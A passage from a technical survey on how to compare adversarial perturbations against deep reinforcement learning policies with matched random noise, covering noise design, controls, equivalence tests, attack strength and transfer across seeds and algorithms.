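Frame stacks complicate the choice because each frame stays in the policy's input for four steps. FGSM perturbs the whole stack at each step, so the same frame carries a different change each time the policy receives it. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* points out that a real attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory to do this. Other attacks change each frame once, when it arrives, and the change stays with the frame as it moves through the stack. The noise should be applied in the same way as the attack, because the policy has to infer motion from differences between frames. Noise that varies from frame to frame can look like motion, while identical noise in all four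 frames cancels out of the differences.

The choice may matter more for an agent with a memory. DreamerV3, for example, chooses its actions from a running internal summary of everything it has observed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, argue that this summary smooths out isolated pixel noise. Their own attack changes slowly, but mainly to be less noticeable: on a simulated walker, it lowered the return by 26.1% with smoothing over time and by 26.8% without. For a slowly changing attack, noise redrawn at every frame may still be too easy a comparison, because the agent's memory could average it away. One alternative is Gaussian noise that drifts:

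nₜ = ρ nₜ₋₁ + √(1 − ρ²) ξₜ

Here ξₜ is fresh noise, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the pattern changes. The square root keeps the typical size of the noise constant. The experimenter can choose ρ so that the noise changes as much between frames as the attack does.

### Seeds, repeats and a range of budgets

All conditions should use the same list of random seeds, so that none of them gets easier episodes. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library and benchmark for attacks on reinforcement learning agents, makes this list reproducible by computing each episode's seed from the experiment's seed and the episode number. The noise needs its own random number generator, because drawing it from the environment's generator would change the environment's later random events. Shared seeds only ensure that episodes start the same way, since they diverge once the agent takes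 a different action.

A comparison with fixed noise needs many different patterns, because even a hundred episodes with one pattern provide little information about noise in general. If a fixed attack were just another random pattern, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the return more than each of 99 independently drawn patterns.

The gap between the damage done by noise and by an attack shrinks at very small and very large budgets, so testing a single budget can mislead. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* tested values of ε from 0 to 0.01 on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, with agents from three training algorithms. Noise never significantly reduced the return, while one of the fixed patterns cut it by more than half in every experiment once ε reached 0.004. But the tests stopped before noise began to do harm, so they give only a lower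 limit for the gap. Increasing the noise until it does as much damage as the attack is more informative. One can then compare the ratio of the two budgets with the ratio predicted from the number of inputs.

The Pong experiment in Kos and Song's *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* allows a rough version of this comparison. Their agent received 42 × 42 frames. Random noise with a maximum of 0.02 or less had little effect, and noise with a maximum of 0.05 severely degraded play. FGSM succeeded at both budgets they plotted, 0.001 and 0.005. Noise therefore had to be more than 20 times the smaller FGSM budget to severely degrade play.

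Because the noise ran from 0 to its maximum, it also brightened the picture. At a maximum of 0.05, it raised pixel values by an average of 6.4 grey levels, with a standard deviation of 3.7. Uniform brightening made up three quarters of the noise's mean squared size, so the agent may have failed because the picture was brighter rather than because of the random variation. Two further runs would settle this, one with 0.025 added to every pixel and one with noise between −0.025 and 0.025.

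For a linear score with random Gaussian weights on 1,764 pixels, the random part of this noise would need a maximum about 116 times the FGSM budget to match FGSM's typical shift. A factor of 20 therefore isn't evidence that the FGSM direction is special.

### A formal definition of a high-sensitivity direction

Korkmaz builds the comparison with noise into the definition. Let R be the return. A vector v is a high-sensitivity direction for the policy π if there is some ε > 0 for which

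E[R] with aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ + εv)  ≪  E[R] with aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

but, for a random direction r of the same length as v,

E[R] with aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ + εr)  ≈  E[R] with aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

The same v applies at every step, so the definition describes a direction that harms whole episodes rather than one that flips an action in a single frame. The matching noise is therefore a fixed random direction. The definition gives no numerical thresholds for ≪ and ≈, so the experimenter should choose them before running anything. Showing that two returns are about equal requires an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are close.

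To compare games with different scoring, Korkmaz converts returns to an impact:

Impact = (Score_max − Score_set) / (Score_max − Score_min)

Score_max is the clean score, Score_set is the score in the condition under test, and Score_min is the score of an agent that takes the worst possible action in every state. An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent scored as low as the one that always takes the worst action. Impact differs from a percentage drop, which divides the loss by the clean score. Wang and colleagues report a drop of 85.7% for a Pong agent whose score fell from 21 to 3. If the worst actions lead to a score of −21, the impact is 18/42, or 0.43.

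Korkmaz chose the length of the perturbations so that Gaussian noise of that length would have little impact. Across six Atari games, the noise's impact ranged from 0.027 to 0.078. In Pong, noise had an impact of 0.045, while an elastic-net perturbation recomputed in every state had an impact of 0.995. Choosing the length this way ensures that the definition's condition on noise holds, so the experiment only has to test the condition on v. The results therefore apply only to lengths at which noise is nearly harmless.

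### Counting changed actions and measuring the return

The return is what matters in the end, but it mixes two things: how often the perturbation changes an action, and how much those changes cost. To separate them, the experimenter can record N observations from clean episodes, add each kind of perturbation to all of them, and count how often the preferred action changes:

changed share = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ argmaxₐ π(a | sᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ argmaxₐ π(a | sᵢ) ]

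The bracket equals 1 if the action changes and 0 if it doesn't. Noise and attack perturb the same observations here, and no error can affect a later frame. For a robot with continuous actions, the average distance between the clean and perturbed actions serves the same purpose.

Counting changed actions in Atari games takes some care because several action numbers can have the same effect. Pong has six, but they only move the paddle up, move it down or do nothing. Kos and Song identified the duplicates by hand when they mapped their policy's decisions. Without that step, a switch between two versions of "up" would count as a changed action.

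The share of actions an attack changes is a poor measure of the harm it does. On a simulated walking task, Wang and colleagues measured both the loss of return and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Three attacks shifted the action distribution by nearly the same amount, with divergences between 0.73 and 0.78, but lowered the return by 2%, 13% and 19%. PA-AD shifted the distribution most, with a divergence of 1.35, and lowered the return by 17%. Wang and colleagues' own attack lowered it by 26% with a smaller divergence of 1.13. Each figure is an average of only five episodes, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 2% and 19% is large enough to take seriously.

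So the experimenter also has to let the perturbed agent act, so that its errors can accumulate. As a check, Korkmaz computes the action the policy would have taken without the perturbation in every state of the perturbed episode. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot, these unperturbed choices had about the same frequencies as in ordinary play. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber, the frequencies changed a lot, which suggests that the perturbation had taken the agent into situations it rarely meets. A policy may play badly in such situations even on clean frames, and states recorded from clean episodes would not reveal this.

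The two measurements are most useful when their results conflict. If noise changes as many actions as the attack but reduces return much less, the attack must be causing worse mistakes or causing them at worse moments. If noise changes very few actions but still reduces return a lot, small errors are enough to do badly at the task, and the policy's sensitivity to its input is not the main problem.

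### Controls that are harder to beat than plain noise

An adversarial perturbation differs from plain noise in more than its direction. It may have a different mix of large and small changes, have a coarser texture, or be confined to particular parts of the screen or particular times. Any of these properties could harm the policy's performance. Each control below keeps some of these properties and removes others.

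| Control | What it keeps | What equal damage would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels shuffled | Every value, and so every norm and the average brightness | The arrangement of the changes doesn't matter |
| Noise with the same spatial frequencies | The texture and the Euclidean length | Any pattern with that texture would do |
| Sign reversed | Size, texture and location | Changes at those pixels do harm in either direction |
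| Random times | The perturbation and the number of uses | The choice of moment doesn't matter |

Shuffling matters most for sparse perturbations. Suppose an attack turns 28 black pixels white in the frame stack. Gaussian noise of the same Euclidean length would change each of the 28,224 pixels by about 8 grey levels, a different kind of disturbance. Shuffling keeps the 28 white pixels and only moves them. If the attack changes all four frames identically, the experimenter should use the same shuffle for all four to preserve the differences between frames. For a robot, shuffling could move a change in a joint's speed to a joint's angle, so the test needs a separate budget for each variable.

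To make noise with the same spatial frequencies, the experimenter applies a Fourier transform, which expresses the perturbation as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Replacing the phases with random ones and transforming back gives an image with the same balance of coarse and fine texture but without the original's localized shapes. (The random phases have to obey a symmetry rule, or the result won't be real-valued.) Adding the same random phases to the original phases of all four frames preserves the relation between the frames. The drawback of this control is that it turns FGSM's flat pattern of +ε and −ε into noise whose values follow a bell curve, with the highest peaks on an 84 × 84 frame reaching nearly four times ε. The noise therefore matches the attack in Euclidean length but exceeds an l∞ budget of ε.

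Reversing the sign of δ is the easiest of these tests to run. If the scores are linear in the input and δ lowers the chosen action's lead over every other action, then −δ raises that lead by the same amount and the policy's choice stays the same. But this holds only if the attack computes a new δ for each state. A fixed pattern that pushes a Pong policy towards "up" may push it towards "down" when reversed, and the policy may lose just as many points. Clipping can also spoil the test, because −δ has no effect on a black pixel that δ brightened.

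Wang and colleagues ran a related control. Their attack first collects 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future return. It then extracts the 32 directions that best summarise them and uses only combinations of those directions. For the control, they substituted 32 random directions and kept the optimisation, the smoothing over time and the budget the same. The loss of return fell from 26.1% to 6.9%, and the KL divergence from 1.13 to 0.058. So neither the smoothness over time nor the small number of directions explains the attack's strength.

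This control is a stricter test than noise because it still optimises the perturbation. With a linear score and a Euclidean budget, the best combination of 32 random directions shifts the score 5.7 times as much as one typical random direction. But the control can't rule out an effect of texture. Random directions look like television static, and if the 32 chosen directions are smoother, the policy may simply respond more to smooth patterns. Noise with the same spatial frequencies as the chosen directions would test that.

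### When the perturbation is applied

Kos and Song tried two ways of attacking a Pong agent with fewer computations. Perturbing only every tenth frame wasn't very effective, apparently because the nine clean frames in between were enough for the agent to recover. Computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it for the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. (Their text gives the budget for this test as 0.001, but their figure headings give it as 0.005.)

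Kos and Song also tried choosing which frames to perturb. In Pong, the agent's value estimate rises shortly before the agent scores. Perturbing only the frames where the estimate was above 1.4, an average of 120 per episode, did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, an average of 125 per episode. Since the number of perturbed frames was almost equal, the extra damage must have come from the timing.

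The difference could come from which frames the value function selects or from how those frames are grouped. High-value frames probably come in unbroken runs, since the value estimate rises and falls gradually, while every tenth frame is always isolated. The reuse experiment suggests that persistence alone makes a big difference. A better control would keep the runs and shift the whole schedule by a random amount. If the shifted schedule did just as much damage, the runs would be enough to explain the result.

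The frames used to compute a fixed pattern matter too. Pan and colleagues took the first 60 frames of a TORCS drive and computed one pattern from the 12 frames in which the estimated values of the actions differed most, and another from the 12 in which they differed least. The reward fell to 30.3 with the first pattern but only to 302.5 with the second, although both had the same budget. Comparing a perturbation with noise therefore tests the attacker's choice of frames as well as the policy.

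### Noise against weak and strong attacks on simulated robots

In one of the more complete comparisons, Sun and colleagues tested random noise alongside two heuristic and two learned attacks on agents that control four simulated robots. Each entry is the mean return and standard deviation over 50 episodes under an l∞ budget.

| | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 11 | 17 | 17 | 111 |
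| Budget | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Clean | 3,167 ± 542 | 4,472 ± 635 | 7,117 ± 98 | 5,687 ± 758 |
| Random | 2,101 ± 793 | 3,007 ± 1,200 | 5,486 ± 1,378 | 5,261 ± 1,005 |
| Heuristic: maximal action difference | 1,410 ± 655 | 2,869 ± 1,271 | 1,836 ± 866 | 1,759 ± 828 |
| Heuristic: separately trained Q estimate | 794 ± 238 | 1,336 ± 654 | 489 ± 758 | 268 ± 227 |
| Learned: attacker trained directly on the return | 636 ± 9 | 1,086 ± 516 | −660 ± 218 | −872 ± 436 |
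| Learned: PA-AD | 160 ± 136 | 804 ± 130 | −356 ± 307 | −2,580 ± 872 |

Random noise alone reduced Hopper's and Walker's returns by about a third, HalfCheetah's by 23% and Ant's by 7%. The reduction under PA-AD was 2.8 times as large as under noise for Hopper, 2.5 times for Walker, 4.6 times for HalfCheetah and 19 times for Ant. Ant has by far the most inputs and by far the largest ratio, as we would expect from the geometry. But Walker and HalfCheetah have the same number of inputs and quite different ratios, so the number of inputs doesn't fully explain the differences.

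The result on Walker also depends heavily on the choice of attack. Walker's return was 2,869 under the maximal action difference attack and 3,007 under random noise. The standard deviations were about 1,200 over 50 episodes, so the standard error of the difference is about 250 and the two returns are statistically indistinguishable. An experimenter who had run only this attack would have concluded that adversarial perturbations harm Walker no more than noise does. PA-AD, with the same budget, reduced the return to 804.

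The same thing can happen when a strong method fails to train. On Atari frames, the attacker trained directly on the return did not converge to a good attack in the time PA-AD needed. In Seaquest, a DQN scored 10,650 on clean frames, 8,177 under noise and 8,152 under this attacker, but 2,304 under PA-AD. The budget was 0.0005, an eighth of a grey level, and even noise that small lowered the score by 23%. In Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, noise left the DQN's perfect score of 21 unchanged, while PA-AD reduced it to −21.

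### A driving policy from 2025

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars to turn left across oncoming traffic. The policy receives the car's speed and heading, and the relative distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. Under a learned attack with an l∞ budget of 0.05, the success rate of an agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, fell from 100% to 1%. An agent trained against the attacker still succeeded in 87% of episodes.

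Fan and colleagues also tested random noise, drawn from a sphere of radius 0.05. The action of their robust agent never changed by more than 0.15, while that of an earlier robust agent sometimes changed by more than 0.2. These results can't be compared with those of the attack, for two reasons. First, the sphere limits the Euclidean length of the noise to 0.05, but the attack could change every input by 0.05. If the observation consists of 20 numbers, the attack could be 4.5 times as long as the noise. Second, they report changes in action for the noise, not collisions, so the test doesn't show how many of the crashes would have been caused by noise of the same size as the attack.

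Another test by Fan and colleagues comes closer to a matched comparison. They moved five recorded observations along the direction in which the action changes fastest, and also along a direction at right angles to it, with a total Euclidean length of at most 0.1. As expected, the actions changed more along the first direction. The most stable of the ordinary and earlier robust agents in this test was trained with an algorithm called TD3, yet it succeeded in only 5% of episodes under the learned attack. Fan and colleagues conclude that local smoothness doesn't guarantee robustness. The TD3 result also illustrates why measuring changes in action can't replace measuring driving performance.

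### A 2026 benchmark without a noise condition

Mohan and colleagues tested agents from three training algorithms on landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a highway. They combined these agents with three attacks, a clean baseline and a range of defences, giving 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the most influential inputs. No condition used random noise as an attack, although the library would allow users to add it.

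Comparing attacks with random noise matters more for LunarLander than for Atari because LunarLander has only 8 inputs, so in a linear model the best direction beats typical noise by a factor of at most 2.8. FGSM lowered a DQN's score, averaged over all budgets, to 79% of the clean level. Noise of the same size might have done nearly as much, or nothing at all. The benchmark can rank attacks and defences, but its results don't show how much of any loss is due to the attack's choice of direction.

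Under attack, the PPO agent on LunarLander scored 128% to 147% of its clean score. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the agent being weak, so that small perturbations help it by acting as "implicit noise". That is plausible, and running the agent with random noise would test it directly. If they are right, random noise should raise the score too.

Part of the answer may already exist in unpublished results. One of the defences tested adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each input. Running this defence without an attack would provide a noise condition, with noise of about the same Euclidean length as an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.01. The published table of results covers only the attacked runs.

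The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 times its clean level in all 21 combinations of attack and defence in the table, including a defence that cut another highway agent's score to about 0.15 times its clean level. An agent that takes nearly the same action whatever it observes would also produce this result. Counting how often perturbing recorded observations changes the agent's action would show whether it is robust or ignores its input.

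## When an attack does no more damage than noise

In the Atari game JamesBond, Korkmaz measured an impact of 0.038 both for C&W perturbations recomputed in every state and for Gaussian noise of the same length. Each figure is an average over only ten episodes, with a standard error of 0.050 for the attack and 0.063 for the noise, so the true impacts could be quite far apart. The equal averages therefore don't establish that the policy has no particular weakness in the directions that C&W finds.

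### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this. With so few episodes, the data rarely will. In JamesBond, such a test would miss a true difference of 0.10 more than three times in four. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful difference, or that the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one.

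Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption. The experimenter first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference in impact that would matter, and then tries to reject two hypotheses. One is that the attack does at least δ more damage than noise, and the other is that it does at least δ less. If D is the measured difference (attack minus noise) and SE is its standard error, the test statistics are

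t₁ = (D + δ) / SE and t₂ = (D − δ) / SE

The two impacts count as equivalent at the 5% level if t₁ is above the 95th percentile of the t distribution and t₂ is below the 5th. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for D lies entirely between −δ and δ. The procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), comes from drug research, where a manufacturer has to show that a generic drug reaches the bloodstream about as well as the original.

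For JamesBond, D is 0 and SE is √(0.050² + 0.063²), or about 0.080. The 90% interval is about ±0.13 with the normal approximation and ±0.14 with the t distribution, which is more accurate for ten episodes. Both intervals extend beyond a margin of ±0.10, so the data don't show equivalence. With standard errors this large, no measured difference could have shown it, because zero is already the most favorable value.

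The experimenter has to fix the margin in advance. Otherwise, they could see the interval of ±0.14, choose a margin of 0.15, and claim equivalence from the same ten episodes. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. Here that could be the smallest extra loss that would prompt someone to look for its cause.

The number of episodes needed per condition also follows from the margin. If the true difference is zero, the experiment has an 80% chance of showing equivalence when

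n ≈ (σ_A² + σ_N²) (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where σ_A and σ_N are the standard deviations between episodes under attack and under noise. For JamesBond these are √10 times the standard errors, or 0.158 and 0.199, which gives about 55 episodes per condition for a margin of 0.10. Halving the margin would raise that to about 220. If the attack really did 0.05 more damage than noise, showing that the difference is below 0.10 would take about 160.

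To claim that an attack does *no more* damage than noise, one only needs to reject the hypothesis that it does at least δ more, which takes about 40 episodes. The other test is still worth running, because an attack that does clearly less damage than noise is probably faulty. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, for example, an adversarially trained Hopper agent scored 2,101 on clean observations, 2,058 under noise and 3,156 under an attack guided by value estimates. The agent scored highest under the attack, so the value estimates were evidently a poor guide to what would hurt it.

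An experimenter who tries several attacks can test each one separately. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents that plan with a learned model, reports three such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, because its conclusion requires all three to succeed. The same reasoning applies to a claim that none of the attacks does more damage than noise.

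### What a null result can mean

Even a successful equivalence test covers only the attack the experimenter ran. Under the same l2 bound in JamesBond, Korkmaz also tried a sparse perturbation, computed in one state and then added to every state of another episode. Its impact was 0.612, with a standard error of 0.040. It kept pushing the policy toward one action, and repeating that action stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. Perturbations recomputed in every state led to different actions each time and did much less harm.

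The C&W result in JamesBond is therefore probably a case of changed actions that cost little reward. The action on the other side of the nearest decision boundary may be one that the policy rated nearly as highly. This is one of several ways in which an attack can do no more damage than noise, and each looks different in the data:

| Cause | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Weak or badly tuned attack | More steps, a different loss or a trained attacker lowers the return further |
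| Gradients that carry no information | The attack's loss barely rises, or random search raises it more |
| Policy that resists perturbations | The return holds up under every attack, including trained ones |
| Low-dimensional state | The worst of a few hundred noise samples shifts the action almost as much as the attack does |
| Noise that already ruins the policy | Both returns are near the minimum, and a gap opens at smaller budgets |
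| Changed actions that cost no reward | Many actions change, but the return doesn't |

An equivalence test can't detect when noise alone ruins the policy. If noise and attack both reduce a Pong agent's score to −21 in every episode, the difference is always zero and the test passes at any margin. The experimenter should therefore first check that the noise has only a small effect, and lower the perturbation budget if it doesn't.

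A low-dimensional state limits how much more damage a chosen direction can do than noise in a single step, but not over a whole episode. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, an ordinary Hopper agent, whose state has only 11 dimensions, lost 158 points to noise, with a standard error of about 140. It lost 3,002 points to an attacker trained on the return. So the small state alone can't explain why an attack on Hopper might do no more damage than noise.

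### Gradients that carry no information

A gradient attack can fail because its loss is flat where the search begins. The maximal action difference attack is an example. If a robot's policy draws its actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and fixed variances σᵢ², the divergence that this attack maximises, for a perturbed observation ŝ, is

KL(ŝ) = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

At the clean observation, where ŝ = s, the divergence is zero. This is its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too, and a plain gradient search that starts there never moves, however fragile the policy is. The agent then plays as well as it does without an attack, and the attack looks weaker than noise.

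A plain gradient search gets stuck at the clean observation, and the usual remedy is to add random noise to each step. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found an error in the original code for this method, which many later projects had copied. The training method that uses the search raises the budget gradually from zero, and while the budget was small, the error made the noisy search nearly the same as the plain one. They also tried a search that starts with a tiny random displacement and computes the gradient there. One step of this search produced larger divergences than ten steps of the noisy search.

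Other causes lie in the policy or its preprocessing. If the policy is almost certain of its action, the gradient of a loss based on log-probabilities can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A loss based on the difference between raw action scores, as in C&W, avoids this. If the agent rounds its input to whole grey levels, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to compute the gradient as if the step weren't there.

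A few checks reveal most of these faults. The attack's loss should rise over its steps, and an iterated attack should reach at least as high a loss as a one-step attack with the same budget. Random search within the same budget shouldn't find a higher loss than the gradient attack does. If the budget is large enough to replace the whole observation, the attack should succeed against any policy that uses its input. If a check fails, the attack has to be fixed before its result can count as evidence about the policy.

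### Strengthening the attack

It makes sense to start with FGSM, which needs the least compute, and stop as soon as an attack clearly does more damage than noise. If FGSM does no better than noise, the next step is PGD with more iterations, several random starting points and more than one loss. Given the JamesBond result, it is also worth reusing one perturbation across all states, which takes almost no extra compute. If none of this works, the experimenter has to train a separate estimate of Q to guide the perturbations, and then an attacker that learns directly from the return.

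Sun and colleagues' results for Walker showed the risk of stopping early, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* gives a starker case. Its tests of ordinary PPO agents gave these mean returns and standard deviations over 50 episodes:

| | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4,662 ± 22 | 3,081 ± 638 |
| Random noise | 4,628 ± 21 | 2,923 ± 767 |
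| Guided by value estimates from training | 4,584 ± 15 | 2,035 ± 1,035 |
| Maximal action difference | 4,507 ± 675 | 1,763 ± 619 |
| Guided by a separately trained Q estimate | 1,062 ± 150 | 756 ± 36 |
| Attacker trained directly on the return | 719 ± 1,079 | 79 ± 2 |
| PA-AD | 336 ± 252 | 823 ± 182 |

On Walker, the attack guided by value estimates from training lowered the agent's return by 44 points more than noise did, with a 90% interval of about ±6. The difference is statistically significant but less than 1% of the clean return, so the attack and the noise are equivalent under a margin of 2% of that return, or 93 points. Yet PA-AD, with the same budget, reduced the same agent's return to 336.

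The maximal action difference attack lowered the score by 121 points more than noise did, but the interval was about ±160, so the result is inconclusive. Scores under the attack had a standard deviation of 675, compared with about 20 for clean play. A single early fall in 50 episodes would produce a spread of about that size. An average can hide such rare failures, so the experimenter should also look at individual episodes.

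PA-AD was the strongest attack on Walker, but the attacker trained directly on the return was the strongest on Hopper. An experimenter therefore needs to try both before claiming that a policy is robust.

### How many attackers a robustness claim takes

How much damage a learned attacker does depends on its own training settings, such as its learning rate, so Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers against each agent they evaluated, on three simulated robots. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. The 2,328 attackers were 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 trained directly on the return, and 432 that used a separately trained Q estimate. They covered 776 combinations of settings, with three random seeds for each. Every attacker then played 1,000 test episodes, for a total of about 2.3 million per agent.

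A companion paper from the same month, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), reports the computing time in detail. With the same number of attackers and episodes, testing one training method on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours, 935 of them for PA-AD. Testing eight training methods on three robots took about 33,168 CPU-hours, not counting the tests used to choose which agents to report. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units. A similar sweep against a policy that plays from images would presumably take far more computing time.

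The numbers are so large because settings that work well against one policy often fail against another. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam and colleagues tried 432 PA-AD settings against agents from six robust training methods and picked the strongest 5% (about 22) for each method. The six sets had little overlap, so an experimenter can't simply reuse the settings from an earlier paper.

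Testing a random sample of settings takes less compute than testing a full grid. Andam and colleagues tried samples of up to 56 settings for the attack that uses a separately trained Q estimate. None produced a stronger attacker than the full grid did, though the larger samples came close. They tested only one type of attack against one type of agent, but a few dozen random settings look like a reasonable start for anyone without the compute for thousands of attackers.

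Averaging over attackers can mislead too. When Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 attacks, an agent that some attacks had ruined ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never failed badly. They recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. But the lowest of thousands of averages is partly due to bad luck, so the experimenter should rerun the strongest attacker on new episodes before comparing it with noise.

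Andam and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah agent that resisted attack, using Radial, a method that minimises an upper bound on the training loss under any allowed perturbation. The agent scored 4,054 on clean observations and 4,028 under the strongest of the 2,328 attackers. The standard deviation between episodes was 533, which gives each average a standard error of about 17, so the lowest of the 2,328 averages could fall 26 points below the clean score by chance. The same training method did not protect the other robots. Hopper's score fell from 3,487 to 859, and Walker's from 3,114 to 543.

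Radial does not always protect HalfCheetah either. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* also tested Radial on HalfCheetah with the same budget, and the return fell from 4,739 to 1,327. The two studies used different code and chose which agent to report differently. Andam and colleagues reported the agents that held up best under attack, while the other study trained 17 agents per method and reported the median performance. The results from the 2,328 attackers are therefore strong evidence that one particular policy is robust, but much weaker evidence that Radial reliably produces robust policies.

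### Why more episodes cannot replace more policies

Two policies trained with the same algorithm and settings can differ a lot, because the random seed determines a network's initial weights and the chance events of its training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) described ten training runs on HalfCheetah that differed only in their seeds. Split into two groups of five, the runs gave learning curves so far apart that a t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

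Vulnerability to attack can vary between seeds as well. Suppose an experimenter trains n policies and runs m episodes of each under attack and m under noise. The average difference in impact then has variance

σ² / n + τ² / (n · m)

where σ² is the variance of the true difference between policies. The other variance, τ², is the sum of the two variances between episodes, about 0.065 for JamesBond. More episodes shrink only the second term. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, make the same point about classifiers, where a larger test set can't make up for too few training runs.

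Suppose σ is 0.10. With 100 episodes per condition from a single policy, the standard error is 0.103, and even a million episodes wouldn't bring it below 0.10. Using ten policies with ten episodes each reduces it to 0.041. An experimenter with only one policy also can't estimate σ. They would calculate a standard error of only 0.025 from the episodes and could wrongly declare equivalence within 0.10 for the whole training method.

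The remedy is to calculate one difference between attack and noise for each policy, then run the equivalence test on those differences. Under the same assumptions and with ten episodes per condition, the test would need about 16 policies to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.10. Each policy would also need its own learned attackers. At 1,382 CPU-hours for a full sweep, 16 policies would take about 22,000 CPU-hours for one robot.

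Few experiments are this large. Knopov and Shvai compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each, and found average scores within 0.006 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave p = 0.33. They later calculated that, even if the methods were identical, two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and that they would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

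Many episodes of one policy are enough when the question is about that policy alone, for example before deploying it. Korkmaz's standard errors for JamesBond describe variation between episodes, so even 55 episodes per condition would settle only whether C&W does more damage than noise to the policies in that experiment, not to a network trained from another seed.

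## Whether a perturbation works on other states, policies and games

A perturbation that does far more damage than noise may still exploit a weakness specific to one trained network. The simplest check is to add it to the observations of a second network, trained on the same game from a different random seed. The perturbation should harm the second network's play more than noise does if it alters a feature that both networks learned, but not if the weakness is specific to the first.

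Beating noise on a second network takes very little similarity between the two, though. Suppose both policies have linear scores, with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ whose cosine similarity is c. The best perturbation of length ε for the first policy shifts the second policy's score by cε‖w₂‖₂, while random noise typically shifts it by ε‖w₂‖₂/√d. The ratio is

transferred shift / typical random shift = c√d

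For a stack of four 84 × 84 frames, a similarity of only 0.05, or an angle of about 87 degrees, makes the transferred perturbation 8.4 times as strong as noise. It is still only a twentieth as strong as the best attack on the second policy. A useful result therefore compares the transferred perturbation with both:

transferred share = (I_transfer − I_noise) / (I_direct − I_noise)

Each I is an impact on the second policy, and I_direct is the impact of an attack computed on that policy itself. A share of 0 means the perturbation has no more impact than noise, and a share of 1 means it has as much impact as the direct attack. The share doesn't estimate c, because return doesn't fall in proportion to the shift in a score.

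### Steps of a transfer test

The experimenter computes a perturbation on a source policy and then measures a target policy's return under four conditions: no perturbation, matched noise, the transferred perturbation, and a direct attack. The noise has to be tested on the target too, because the target may be more sensitive to noise than the source. Later tests can move progressively further from the original conditions.

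| Transfer to | What changes | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Other states | The frame | The network and the game |
| Other seeds | Initial weights and training experience | The game, algorithm, network design and preprocessing |
| Other algorithms | The training algorithm as well | The game, network design and preprocessing |
| Other games | The game and the network trained on it | The network design and preprocessing |

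If the target plays another game, the experimenter should clip and measure both the perturbation and the noise on that game's frames, because clipping removes more of the negative changes on darker frames. Starting from many source states also helps, since a single one may be unusual.

A transfer test should use perturbations that take up the attack's full budget. In *FLARE*, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) trained a Pong DQN for 200 more episodes, then tested the old perturbations on frames where the original and retrained networks chose the same action without a perturbation. Perturbations that barely crossed the nearest decision boundary led both networks to the same wrong action 12% of the time, compared with 92% for those that used the full budget. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the perturbation barely crossed the original network's decision boundary.

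### Other seeds and other algorithms

Huang and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests on the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They used the training algorithms DQN, TRPO and A3C, the last two of which learn action probabilities directly. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different seeds and kept at most three that scored within 80% of the maximum.

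"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" tests FGSM perturbations computed from the target network itself, from a policy trained with the same algorithm but a different seed, and from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Perturbations computed from the target network often cut the score by half or more with an l∞ budget of only 0.001, and DQN policies were the most vulnerable. Perturbations from another seed did less damage, and those from another algorithm did the least. In most games, even perturbations from another algorithm lowered the score significantly, especially at larger budgets.

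This decline would make sense if each perturbation had one part that affects only one network and another that affects many. But Huang and colleagues report no results for random noise, which might have done some of the same damage at larger budgets. This is plausible in Seaquest, where Sun and colleagues' DQN later lost 23% of its score to noise with a budget of only 0.0005.

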